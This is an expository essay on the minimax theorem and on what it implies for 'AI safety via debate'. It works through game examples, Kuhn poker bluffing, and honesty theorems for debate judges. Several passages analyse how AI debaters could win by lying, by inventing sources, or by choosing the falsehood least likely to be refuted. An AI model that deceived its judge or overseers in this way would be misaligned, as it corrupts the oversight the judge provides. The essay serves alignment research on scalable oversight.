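# What minimax guarantees mean when a game's win condition is not truth

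## What does a minimax guarantee promise?

In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a minimax strategy makes the player's worst-case expected score as high as possible. It guarantees at least that score on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. The mathematician John von Neumann proved the theorem behind this guarantee in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human use ideas that descend from it.

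A minimax guarantee is about score, the number that the game's scoring rule, or win condition, gives each player at the end. The win condition can be a rule, a program or a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge, who names a winner, in the hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth. The minimax theorem alone does not establish this, because connecting score to truth takes further assumptions about the judge and about what the debaters can compute.

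### Strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, illustrates this with chess. A strategy for White is a set of instructions for every situation in which White might have to move, and changing the instruction for a single situation makes it a different strategy. Nobody could write out such a list, since the tree of possible games already has 421 nodes after one move by each side. But the idea lets a mathematician treat a long game as a single choice by each player, because the two plans together determine the result.

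A player's payoff is the number they receive at the end of the game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so one table of payoffs describes both sides. A game whose payoffs add up to a constant, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is strategically the same, because shifting every payoff by a fixed amount doesn't change which plan a player prefers.

Players may also randomise. A randomised (or "mixed") strategy assigns a probability to each plan, and its payoff is the average over the draws. Randomising helps when an opponent can exploit predictability. In Forgó's example of a penalty kick, with invented but plausible numbers, a kicker who always aims at the same side can be sure of only 5 goals in 10 attempts, because the goalkeeper will learn to move that way. A kicker who mixes the three directions in the right proportions can expect about 7.2, whatever the goalkeeper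 does.

### A worked example

A smaller game shows the whole calculation. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the table gives the row player's payoff. The column player gets the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose first that neither player randomises. Either row can end in −1, so −1 is the most the row player can guarantee. The column player does best by choosing column 2, which holds the row player to 1 at most. Because these two values differ, one player would always gain by switching from any pair of fixed choices. If the column player picks column 2, the row player prefers row 2. The column player then prefers column 1, so the row player switches to row 1, and the column player goes back to column 2.

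Now let the row player choose row 1 with probability p. The average payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5, and both payoffs are then 1/5. Roth (2026) solves a game of the same shape by equalising the opponent's options in this way, in the lecture slides *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*.

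The table happens to be symmetric, so the same arithmetic shows that the column player can hold the row player to an average of 1/5 by choosing column 1 with probability 2/5. Since the row player can secure that average and the column player can prevent a higher one, 1/5 is the value of the game.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as how far its worst case falls short of the game's value, which here is 1/5. A row player who tosses a fair coin to choose between the rows averages 1/2 against column 1 and 0 against column 2. The worst case is 0, so the exploitability is 1/5. Always playing row 1 secures only −1, for an exploitability of 6/5. The minimax mix has an exploitability of zero.

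The column player in this game loses 1/5 a round on average even with perfect play, because the table favours the row player. The theorem guarantees a player only the value of the game, which can be a loss. Brown and Sandholm (2019), whose program Pluribus defeated professionals at six-player poker, give the condition under which equilibrium strategies deserve their common description as unbeatable: in a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy does not lose in expectation provided that the rules give neither side an advantage or the players swap sides.

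The minimax strategy also isn't always the most profitable one. Against someone who always picks column 1, playing row 1 every time earns 2 a round, while the minimax mix earns exactly 1/5, as it does against every strategy in this game. Minimax can do better in more complicated games. In poker, as Brown and Sandholm point out, an opponent who makes mistakes loses on average to an equilibrium strategy. But a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness can be exploited in turn, since the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

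The minimax mix is also not a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. The example has no dominant strategy, because row 1 is the better reply to column 1 and row 2 is the better reply to column 2.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Write V(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the randomised strategy x and the column player uses y. The minimax theorem for finite games is then:

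max over x of (min over y of V(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of V(x, y)).

The left side is the max-min, the most the row player can secure when they announce x and the column player then responds. The right side is the min-max, what the row player can get when the column player announces first. Roth describes the difference as a question of who goes first. Announcing a strategy can never help in a zero-sum game, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The surprising half of the theorem is that announcing doesn't hurt either, as long as the player announces the probabilities and keeps the actual draw secret.

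The equality was not obvious to mathematicians. Émile Borel, who saw the importance of randomised strategies before von Neumann did, tried and failed to prove it, and according to Forgó came to doubt that it held in general. Von Neumann proved it using a fixed-point theorem from topology. Roth gives a more elementary proof based on repeated play.

Suppose the min-max were larger than the max-min, and the two players played many rounds. The column player sets each round's probabilities with a learning algorithm that shifts weight towards the columns that have done well so far, and the row player always gives the best reply to the current probabilities. Since the row player moves second every time, the row player's average payoff is at least the min-max. But over many rounds the algorithm is known to do almost as well as the best single column would have done in hindsight. That keeps the row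 player's average payoff to at most the max-min plus an error that shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. The difference between the min-max and the max-min can be no larger than this error, however small it gets, so the min-max can't be larger than the max-min.

The learning algorithm in this proof uses only the payoffs it receives after each round and has no access to the full payoff table. The proof holds whether the payoffs measure prize money, a judge's verdicts, or anything else, so changing the scoring rule can change the kind of conduct the guarantee supports.

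The theorem requires two players whose payoffs are exactly opposed and who are free to randomise, although randomising is unnecessary in games like chess, where players alternate and nothing is hidden or left to chance. It also requires a finite number of strategies, or some other condition in place of finiteness, because some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value. The guarantee holds against any opponent, so the row player in the example secures 1/5 whether the opponent plays well, badly or at random.

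### Why any equilibrium will do

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it for any number of players and any payoffs, and proved that every finite game has at least one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies, so the equilibrium in the worked example is for both players to use their 2/5 mix.

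A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria without causing a problem for the players, because all the equilibria have the same value and each player can choose a strategy from any of them. To see why, suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Switching from x to x′ against y cannot help the row player, who wants V to be large, so V(x′, y) is at most V(x, y). Switching from y′ to y against x′ cannot help the column player, who wants V to be small, so V(x′, y′) is at most V(x′, y). Therefore V(x′, y′) is at most V(x, y). Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so all four payoffs are equal, and the crossed pairs (x′, y) and (x, y′) are also equilibria.

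A player needs to compute only one equilibrium strategy, without guessing which one the opponent has in mind. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. The paper describes the result as "perfect defence" and restricts its work to two-player zero-sum games because the guarantee means less outside them.

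A minimax guarantee can leave behaviour hard to predict, because several strategies may secure the game's value and differ in every respect except the score. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) starts from the observation that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them to serve some other aim.

Interchangeability can fail when payoffs are not opposed. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gives a counterexample in which two players each choose one of two options, and both receive 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, each gets −10. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin and get −4.5 on average, so the equilibria also differ in value. The coin toss is each player's max-min strategy, so a player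 who insists on the best worst case gets −4.5 on average, although both could get 1 by matching.

With three players, keeping the payoffs zero-sum does not restore the minimax guarantee. Brown and Sandholm note that anyone can turn a two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and absorbs the difference. In Nash's example, the dummy would pay out 2 whenever the other two match and collect 20 whenever they do not, and those two would be as badly off as before. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, so players who each compute one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI, where Brown worked on Pluribus,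 said when announcing the program that a player in a game of more than two can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

### Debate as a zero-sum game

The debate game of Irving and colleagues fits the two-player pattern. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads everything and decides who won, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows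 a single line of argument through a tree of possible arguments far too large for the judge to read. Researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge.

If statements are limited in length, each debater has a finite, though astronomical, number of possible plans. The minimax theorem then applies as long as the judge is fixed, and the value of the game is the probability of winning that one debater can guarantee and the other can hold them to. The judge must be fixed because the theorem requires the judge to be part of the rules. A judge who had their own payoffs and chose verdicts strategically would be a third player, and the guarantee would fail for the same reason it fails in the Lemonade Stand Game.

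None of this settles whether the winning plan is honest. Irving and colleagues hope it is because they claim, separately, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Later theorists have designed versions of the game and proved results about them. For example, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that, under stated conditions, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, which is a stronger property than a minimax strategy needs to have.

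To find good strategies in practice, Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, training in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. The method goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. The poker program Pluribus computed the core of its strategy this way in eight days on a single 64-core server, starting from random play and using no records of human games. Irving and colleagues' precedent was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which they describe as a debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. A novice could not tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves was good, but could watch two copies play on to the end of the game and then count the score.

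## Why can the same theorem favour honesty or lying?

The minimax theorem has no premise about truth, so a conclusion about honesty needs another premise that ties payoffs to truth. A short construction proves this.

Pick any behaviour b that each player is free to perform or not. Pay each player 1 for doing b, and charge each player 1 when the opponent does b. The first player's payoffs are then:

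| | Opponent does b | Opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does b | 0 | 1 |
| Does not | −1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum because the second player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed. Doing b earns 1 more than not doing it, whatever the opponent does, so b is a dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, both players do b, and the value of the game is 0.

The minimax theorem applies to a game that rewards true answers, and minimax play in that game is honest. The theorem also applies if the game rewards false answers, but minimax play is then dishonest. So honesty doesn't follow from the theorem's premises alone.

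A real debate can reward lying even if nobody intends it to, because the judge can't reward truth directly. A judge who recognised the true answer on sight wouldn't need a debate. Judges instead reward something they can observe, such as an argument that survives every reply, or one that merely sounds good. Whether this favours the truth depends on the judge, the question and the debaters, and theorems that show honesty is favoured make assumptions about these. For instance, when Li and colleagues prove that honesty is dominant, the result depends on the design of their protocol, much as the dominance of b here depends on the payment rule.

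### One debate, three judges

A slightly richer game shows how much depends on the judge. Speaker A opens with either a true answer or a false one, and knows which. Speaker B doesn't know, and replies by either checking the answer or attacking it with rhetoric. The judge then names a winner. Since B can't react to whether A lied, the game works as if both speakers chose at the same time.

The table gives A's probability of winning under three different judges. The numbers are fictitious and serve only as an illustration.

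| | True answer, B checks | True answer, B uses rhetoric | False answer, B checks | False answer, B uses rhetoric | A's minimax strategy | Value for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Always honest | 0.7 |
| Judge 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Lies half the time | 0.5 |
| Judge 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Always lies | 0.6 |

Under Judge 1, A does better with a true answer than a false one, whichever reply B gives, and checking is B's better reply to either answer. So A is always honest, B always checks, and A wins 70% of the time.

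Under Judge 3, a false answer does better for A than a true one whichever way B replies, so A always lies. B's best response is to check the answer, which limits A to 0.6.

Under Judge 2, A's better answer depends on what B does, because a true answer wins more often against checking and a false one wins more often against rhetoric. If A tells the truth with probability p, A wins with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p when B checks, and 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p when B uses rhetoric. These are equal at p = 1/2, where both are 0.5. If B checks with probability q, A wins with probability 0.3 + 0.3q after a true answer and 0.7 − 0.3q after a false one. These are equal at q = 2/3, so B checks two times in three.

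All three solutions have an exploitability of zero, but honesty can be very exploitable. A speaker who always tells the truth in front of Judge 3 can guarantee only 0.2, which is 0.4 below the value. In front of Judge 2, constant lying is less exploitable than constant honesty because it guarantees 0.4 rather than 0.3.

B's behaviour does not show whether A is honest, since B always checks both under Judge 1, where A never lies, and under Judge 3, where A always lies. The verdict may not show it either. In the equilibrium under Judge 2, A's true and false answers each win half the time, so someone who hears only that A won learns nothing about whether the answer was true. In any randomised equilibrium, the options a player mixes do equally well, because the player would otherwise use the better one more.

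A better-informed opponent does not necessarily encourage honesty. Suppose B could tell whether A's answer was true. B would use that knowledge to win. Under Judge 2, B would attack every true answer with rhetoric, leaving A with 0.3, and check every false one, leaving A with 0.4. A would therefore do best by lying every time.

### What can connect the score to the truth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the debaters' payoffs separately from the truth of their answers. The payoffs depend on the finished dialogue and on one fact that the judge can verify, while another function measures how far an answer is from the truth. A debate counts as truth-promoting only if every equilibrium strategy leads to a true answer, and that has to be proved for each kind of question.

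They also give an example in which neither lying nor a gullible judge causes the failure. The debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge revises beliefs about those facts by the rules of probability. In the smallest version, the world contains many features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether exactly one of two particular features is a 1. The true answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no, but a debater may give any number from 0 to 1. Each debater reveals one feature. A debater's penalty is the distance between their answer and the judge's final estimate, and their reward is the distance between their opponent's answer and that estimate.

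The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen both relevant features. A debater who answers 1/2 can therefore keep it there by revealing an irrelevant feature. That answer then matches the judge's estimate exactly, while an opponent who gave the true answer is off by 1/2 and loses. The only optimal answer is 1/2, which is never true. If each debater could reveal two features, an honest debater could show the judge both relevant ones without help, and the true answer would be optimal. The payment rule is the same in both versions, so the length of the debate makes the difference here.

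A rule with no bearing on the truth can also reward the side that is right. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides. One has 32 supporting examples from history and the other has 8, but the politician has time to look at only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell who is right from that alone.

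The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. Name length is irrelevant to productivity, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. More formally, the politician publishes a table of each economist's chance of winning for every pair of submissions, and each such table defines a different zero-sum game.

One rule that Heckett and Conitzer analyse ranks all possible submissions at random, and whoever submits the higher-ranked one wins. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while one with 8 examples can form only 70. The economist with the weaker case therefore holds the top-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about once in 500 debates.

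The ranking works because the politician verifies every example, and an economist who submits a bad one loses at once. If the economists could invent examples freely, both could submit the set at the top of the ranking, and the politician would learn nothing about productivity from the result. The score is connected to the truth because the facts limit what each side can successfully submit. Even then, good rules can be hard to find. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule always picks the right side is NP-complete, so no fast general method for it is known.

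### Poker and optimal bluffing

A simplified form of poker is a solved game in which optimal play involves misleading the opponent. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces the game to two players and three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player antes one unit and draws a card. The first player either bets one more unit or passes. After a bet, the second player can match it (a call) or give up the ante (a fold). If the first player passes, the second player may bet, and the first player then calls or folds. When both have bet or both have passed, the higher card wins.

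The value of this game is −1/18 for the first player, who loses that much per hand on average against perfect play. Kuhn found that the second player has only one optimal strategy, which includes bluffing. After the first player passes, the second player must bet one time in three when holding the 1, the worst card.

The second player bluffs with the 1 one time in three because that rate makes calling and folding equally good for a first player who holds the 2, has passed, and now faces a bet. The second player holds the 1 or the 3, with equal chances before the bet, and always bets with the 3 but bets with the 1 with probability r. Calling wins 2 units against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, while folding loses 1 unit either way. When each case is weighted by how often it leads to a bet, calling is worth 2r − 2 and folding is worth −(1 + r), which are equal when r = 1/3. The first player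 could gain by always folding the 2 if the second player bluffed less often, or by always calling with it if the second player bluffed more often.

Kuhn's payoff table also shows that a second player who never bluffs by betting with the 1 can guarantee nothing better than an average loss of 1/18 per hand, whereas bluffing lets the same player guarantee an average gain of 1/18.

Whether players need to bluff depends on the payoffs, as one would expect from the construction with b. Kuhn also solved the game for other stakes, and when the bet is twice the ante, bluffing is no longer necessary. The second player can then play optimally by betting only with the 3, the first player never bluffs either, and the game's value is 0.

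A bluff isn't a false statement. The traditional definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), requires a statement, in words or other conventional signs, that the speaker believes to be false. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people without lying to them. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) similarly defines lying in game theory by a message's accepted meaning and deception by its effect. A deceptive message leaves the audience further from the truth than some other available message would have.

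By this standard, the poker bet deceives. A first player with the 2 initially thinks the second player is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. After the second player bets, the first player lowers the probability of the 1 to 1/4. When the second player does hold the 1, the bet has moved a perfectly rational first player away from the truth, even though the first player knows exactly how often the second player bluffs. Sobel finds that deception is typical of randomised equilibria in zero-sum games where one player has private information and the other sees what that player does.

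Lies can also fail to deceive. Sobel discusses a zero-sum game in which one player first announces a move. In equilibrium the announcement is unrelated to what the player then does, so it may well be false, but it misleads nobody because the opponent ignores it.

Kuhn poker therefore shows that minimax play can require deception, but only the Judge 3 example shows that it can require false statements. A poker bluff can mislead the opponent but not change how the hands are scored, because the cards decide every hand that reaches a comparison. Debaters instead try to persuade the judge, whose decision determines the winner.

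### What minimax leaves open

Even when a judge favours honesty, the minimax guarantee covers only the expected score. With Judge 1, an A that plays optimally and always answers honestly still loses three debates in ten, and in each of those the judge rules against a true answer.

Minimax also doesn't determine which of several optimal strategies a player uses. The first player in Kuhn poker has a range of them. At one end, the player never bluffs and always passes at first, even with the 3, the highest card. At the other, the player always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 a third of the time. Every strategy in the range guarantees an expected payoff of at least −1/18, so two first players can both play optimally and differ greatly in how often they mislead.

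Such ties would be rare if payoffs were arbitrary numbers. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) bases its main result on the fact that almost all zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium. Kuhn also knew this, and found it remarkable that a game adapted from real poker had so many solutions. But the payoffs in games people play are seldom arbitrary, and many different lines of play tend to end in the same few results.

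Indifference is most extreme when a player can't avoid the worst result. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Bob can also just pretend to hide a penny, and then Alice gets 0 whatever she guesses. Since she can never get less than 0, every way of guessing is a minimax strategy for her, even saying "heads" every time. Miltersen and Sørensen think she should guess at random, in case Bob makes the mistake of really hiding a penny, but minimax alone doesn't require it.

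A related problem affects strategies computed for larger games. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) point out in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* that a minimax player may give back what it gains from an opponent's mistakes, because minimax only requires it to secure the value of the game.

Debates with a simple verdict have the same feature as the penny game. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a win-or-lose game as one whose only outcomes are 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Suppose that two debaters take turns, that both see everything, and that the transcript determines the verdict. At every point in the debate, one of them can then force a win, and the other can expect only −1 against best play. Because −1 is also the lowest possible score, every move guarantees the losing debater at least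 that much. Every move is therefore optimal, whether the debater concedes, repeats an earlier point or invents a source.

One side can force a win from the first statement on. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters would try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. With a judge of this kind, that can't be literally correct, because a strategy that wins against everything forms an equilibrium with any opposing strategy, including a dishonest one. The harm may be small if people use only the winner's answer, as they do in Kovařík and Carey's model.

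Real opponents make mistakes, so a losing debater has a reason to prefer some moves to others. Irving and colleagues compare the situation to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight. This worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A losing debater might look for a subtle argument that could turn out to matter, which would be useful, but misleading the judge may also raise the chance of winning. If the opponent sometimes fails to find a refutation, the debater's best option is the falsehood most likely to go unanswered.

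Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores might help. The judge would give one debater any number from −1 to 1, and the other would get its negative. A debater would then be worse off taking a gamble that lowered its average score, even if the gamble raised its chance of coming out ahead. The judge would have to provide more information than a simple verdict, and the scores would discourage a lie only if the judge's grades made it lose on average.

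## What do debate's honesty theorems add?

Unlike the minimax theorem, theorems about debate assume that the judge can check the last step of an argument, and that an opponent can force the argument for any false answer to a last step that fails the check. Irving and colleagues prove a theorem for an idealised judge, but for human judges they leave their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, to experiment.

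### From checking answers to judging debates

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

If H answers a question q with no help, it can settle the problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, can first show H a piece of evidence x, then H can settle any problem in the class NP, where "yes" answers have proofs that H can check quickly. Large sudoku grids are an example, since filling one in may take very long but checking a finished grid is easy.

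A second debater, Bob, then replies with y. Alice can force a win if H accepts some x whatever y Bob offers. In the vacation debate, a judge who can compare any two destinations but has no time to survey them all can find the best one this way, because Alice has to name a place that beats every alternative Bob might name.

| Statements | Alice can force a win if | Problems the debate settles |
|---|---|---|
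| 0 | H(q) is true | P |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) is true | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) is true | a class above NP |
| Polynomially many | there is an x₀ such that, for all x₁, there is an x₂ ... such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) is true | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, which contains P, and most computer scientists believe each class is larger than the one inside it. Finding the winner of a board game with a limited number of turns is a PSPACE problem. So is running a simulation for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays short.

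Irving and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result turns every PSPACE problem into a formula like the one in the last row of the table. Alice chooses the values after each "there is" and Bob chooses the values after each "for all", so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The value of the game, meaning Alice's probability of winning under optimal play, is therefore 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a fast verifier back to Chandra and colleagues' 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

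The comparison with AlphaZero, in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, fits this theorem exactly. Black is winning in a position if there is a Black move such that, for every White reply, there is another Black move, and so on, until Black has the higher score under the rules. The game itself defines the truth about who is winning, so Go needs no further premise to connect victory with truth. The question of where to go on vacation has better and worse answers whether or not anyone debates it, so only the judge can connect winning that debate with giving the better answer.

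### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. If the limit is 16, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the right answer is 6. Suppose Alice claims there are 7.

Alice must split her claim into two claims, one about each half of the range. Bob then picks the one he says is false, and Alice must split that claim the same way. Here is one possible debate.

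| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules for Bob.

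Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but Bob or the judge could still have caught the error. If her two smaller claims don't add up to the larger one, the judge notices. If they do add up and the larger claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims is also false, and Bob can pick it. A judge who can only add small numbers and test a single number for primality can therefore settle a question about the whole range. If Alice had said 6 and split her claims truthfully, Bob would have found no false claim to pick.

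The number of halvings grows slowly. A debate over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 halvings. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion.

Both debaters must play well for this to work. If Alice gives the right total of 6 but splits it into 5 and 1, both halves are false and Bob can win against a true answer. If Alice lies and Bob picks a half that happens to be true, she can defend it honestly and win. If she keeps her error in one half each time and Bob guesses which half, he will follow the lie all the way down in only one of 16 debates on average, and with 100 halvings he would have practically no chance. Every lie about the total can be refuted, but Bob must be able to count the primes to find the refutation reliably.

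The same halving method can settle what a deterministic simulation will do. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if each step involves chance. Alice could choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is very improbable, and Bob would have no false step to show the judge.

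### The premise about the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a definition that isolates what the judge contributes. A Proposer states an answer to a yes-or-no question and defends it, and a Responder argues for the opposite answer. They exchange n pairs of arguments, p₁, r₁, ..., pₙ, rₙ, and the judge v then rules yes or no. The judge validates a function h if, for every question x, there is exactly one answer y such that

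there is a p₁ such that, for all r₁, there is a p₂ such that, for all r₂, ..., v(x, p₁, r₁, ..., pₙ, rₙ) = y,

and that answer is h(x). Put simply, exactly one answer to each question can survive every possible reply.

A judge validates nothing if they always side with the first speaker, because the Proposer can then defend both answers, or with the last speaker, because the Proposer can then defend neither. Other judges satisfy the definition but are useless as a guide to truth, such as one who consistently rules for the more popular answer and so validates popularity. Debate therefore needs a judge who validates the truth, meaning that h is the truth and the one defensible answer to every question is the true one.

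With a validating judge, the minimax theorem does yield a conclusion about honesty. The Proposer can guarantee a win by giving the true answer and defending it correctly. A false answer can't guarantee a win, because the Responder has a way to defeat it. All of the Proposer's minimax strategies therefore give the true answer. So does every equilibrium, because equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game are pairs of minimax strategies. Lechner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for debaters who know how the judge will rule. Debaters who must first discover how the judge will rule face a different and harder problem.

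The conclusion constrains the Proposer's answer but not the Responder's strategy. Because the Responder faces certain defeat, all its strategies are optimal by the worst-case standard, and Lechner and colleagues prove that these include one that never challenges anything. The Proposer's reason to be truthful is that a false answer could lose, even if the actual Responder would not find the winning reply.

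Theorem 1 makes the strong assumption that its validating judge rules correctly on the final step every time. Irving and colleagues imagine a person judging a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar field. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and the debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

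The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. In the prime example, these assumptions ensure that Bob gets the correct half every time. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges come with whatever abilities they have. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. The results show that a judge's weakness does not in principle prevent it from supervising much stronger debaters, but they do not show that any particular person is a validating judge.

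### How little the judge has to read

A transcript of polynomial length could still be far too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must look at. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that allows a correct verdict on every question, under the best debate design.

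Their main tool is cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every elementary step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and that step's two inputs and output. If the calculation has m steps, the pointer takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

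A polynomial-time judge's calculation takes a number of steps polynomial in n, the length of the question, so the total amount the judge reads grows only in proportion to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that the problems debate can settle with so little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content.

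The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so k is at least log₂ n. A judge who chooses at random and accepts an error rate of one in three still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

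Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, which is close to the minimum. If the checking calculation takes a trillion steps, their formula gives 43. The judge can read so little because Bob, who again has unlimited computing power, finds the one wrong step. Alice may have to write an enormous amount that nobody reads, and the verdict depends entirely on the judge getting one small check right.

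### Facts that the judge cannot work out

In the prime debate, the judge could test the last claim by arithmetic, but many questions depend on facts that calculation can't reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip. If the judge never sees the coin, debating whether it landed heads or tails is useless.

Suppose that only the two debaters have seen the coin. They can say the same things whether it landed heads or tails. The judge has only their words to go on, so the debaters play the same game, with the same value, in both cases. If exactly one answer can survive every reply, that answer is the same in both cases, so it is false in one of them. No judge can therefore validate the truth about the coin, and giving the debaters more computing power would not help.

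Even a tiny amount of evidence that nobody can fake helps. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge who doesn't see it. Each may reveal one pixel per debate. If Alice falsely claims that some pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. The threat of a reveal therefore discourages lies about many pixels that are never revealed. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games when the players knew how to play.

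Economists reached a similar idea by studying rival parties who hold verifiable evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition, because they can treat a party's silence as evidence against that party. For a naive or poorly informed decision maker, competition is not generally enough, but it helps more if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

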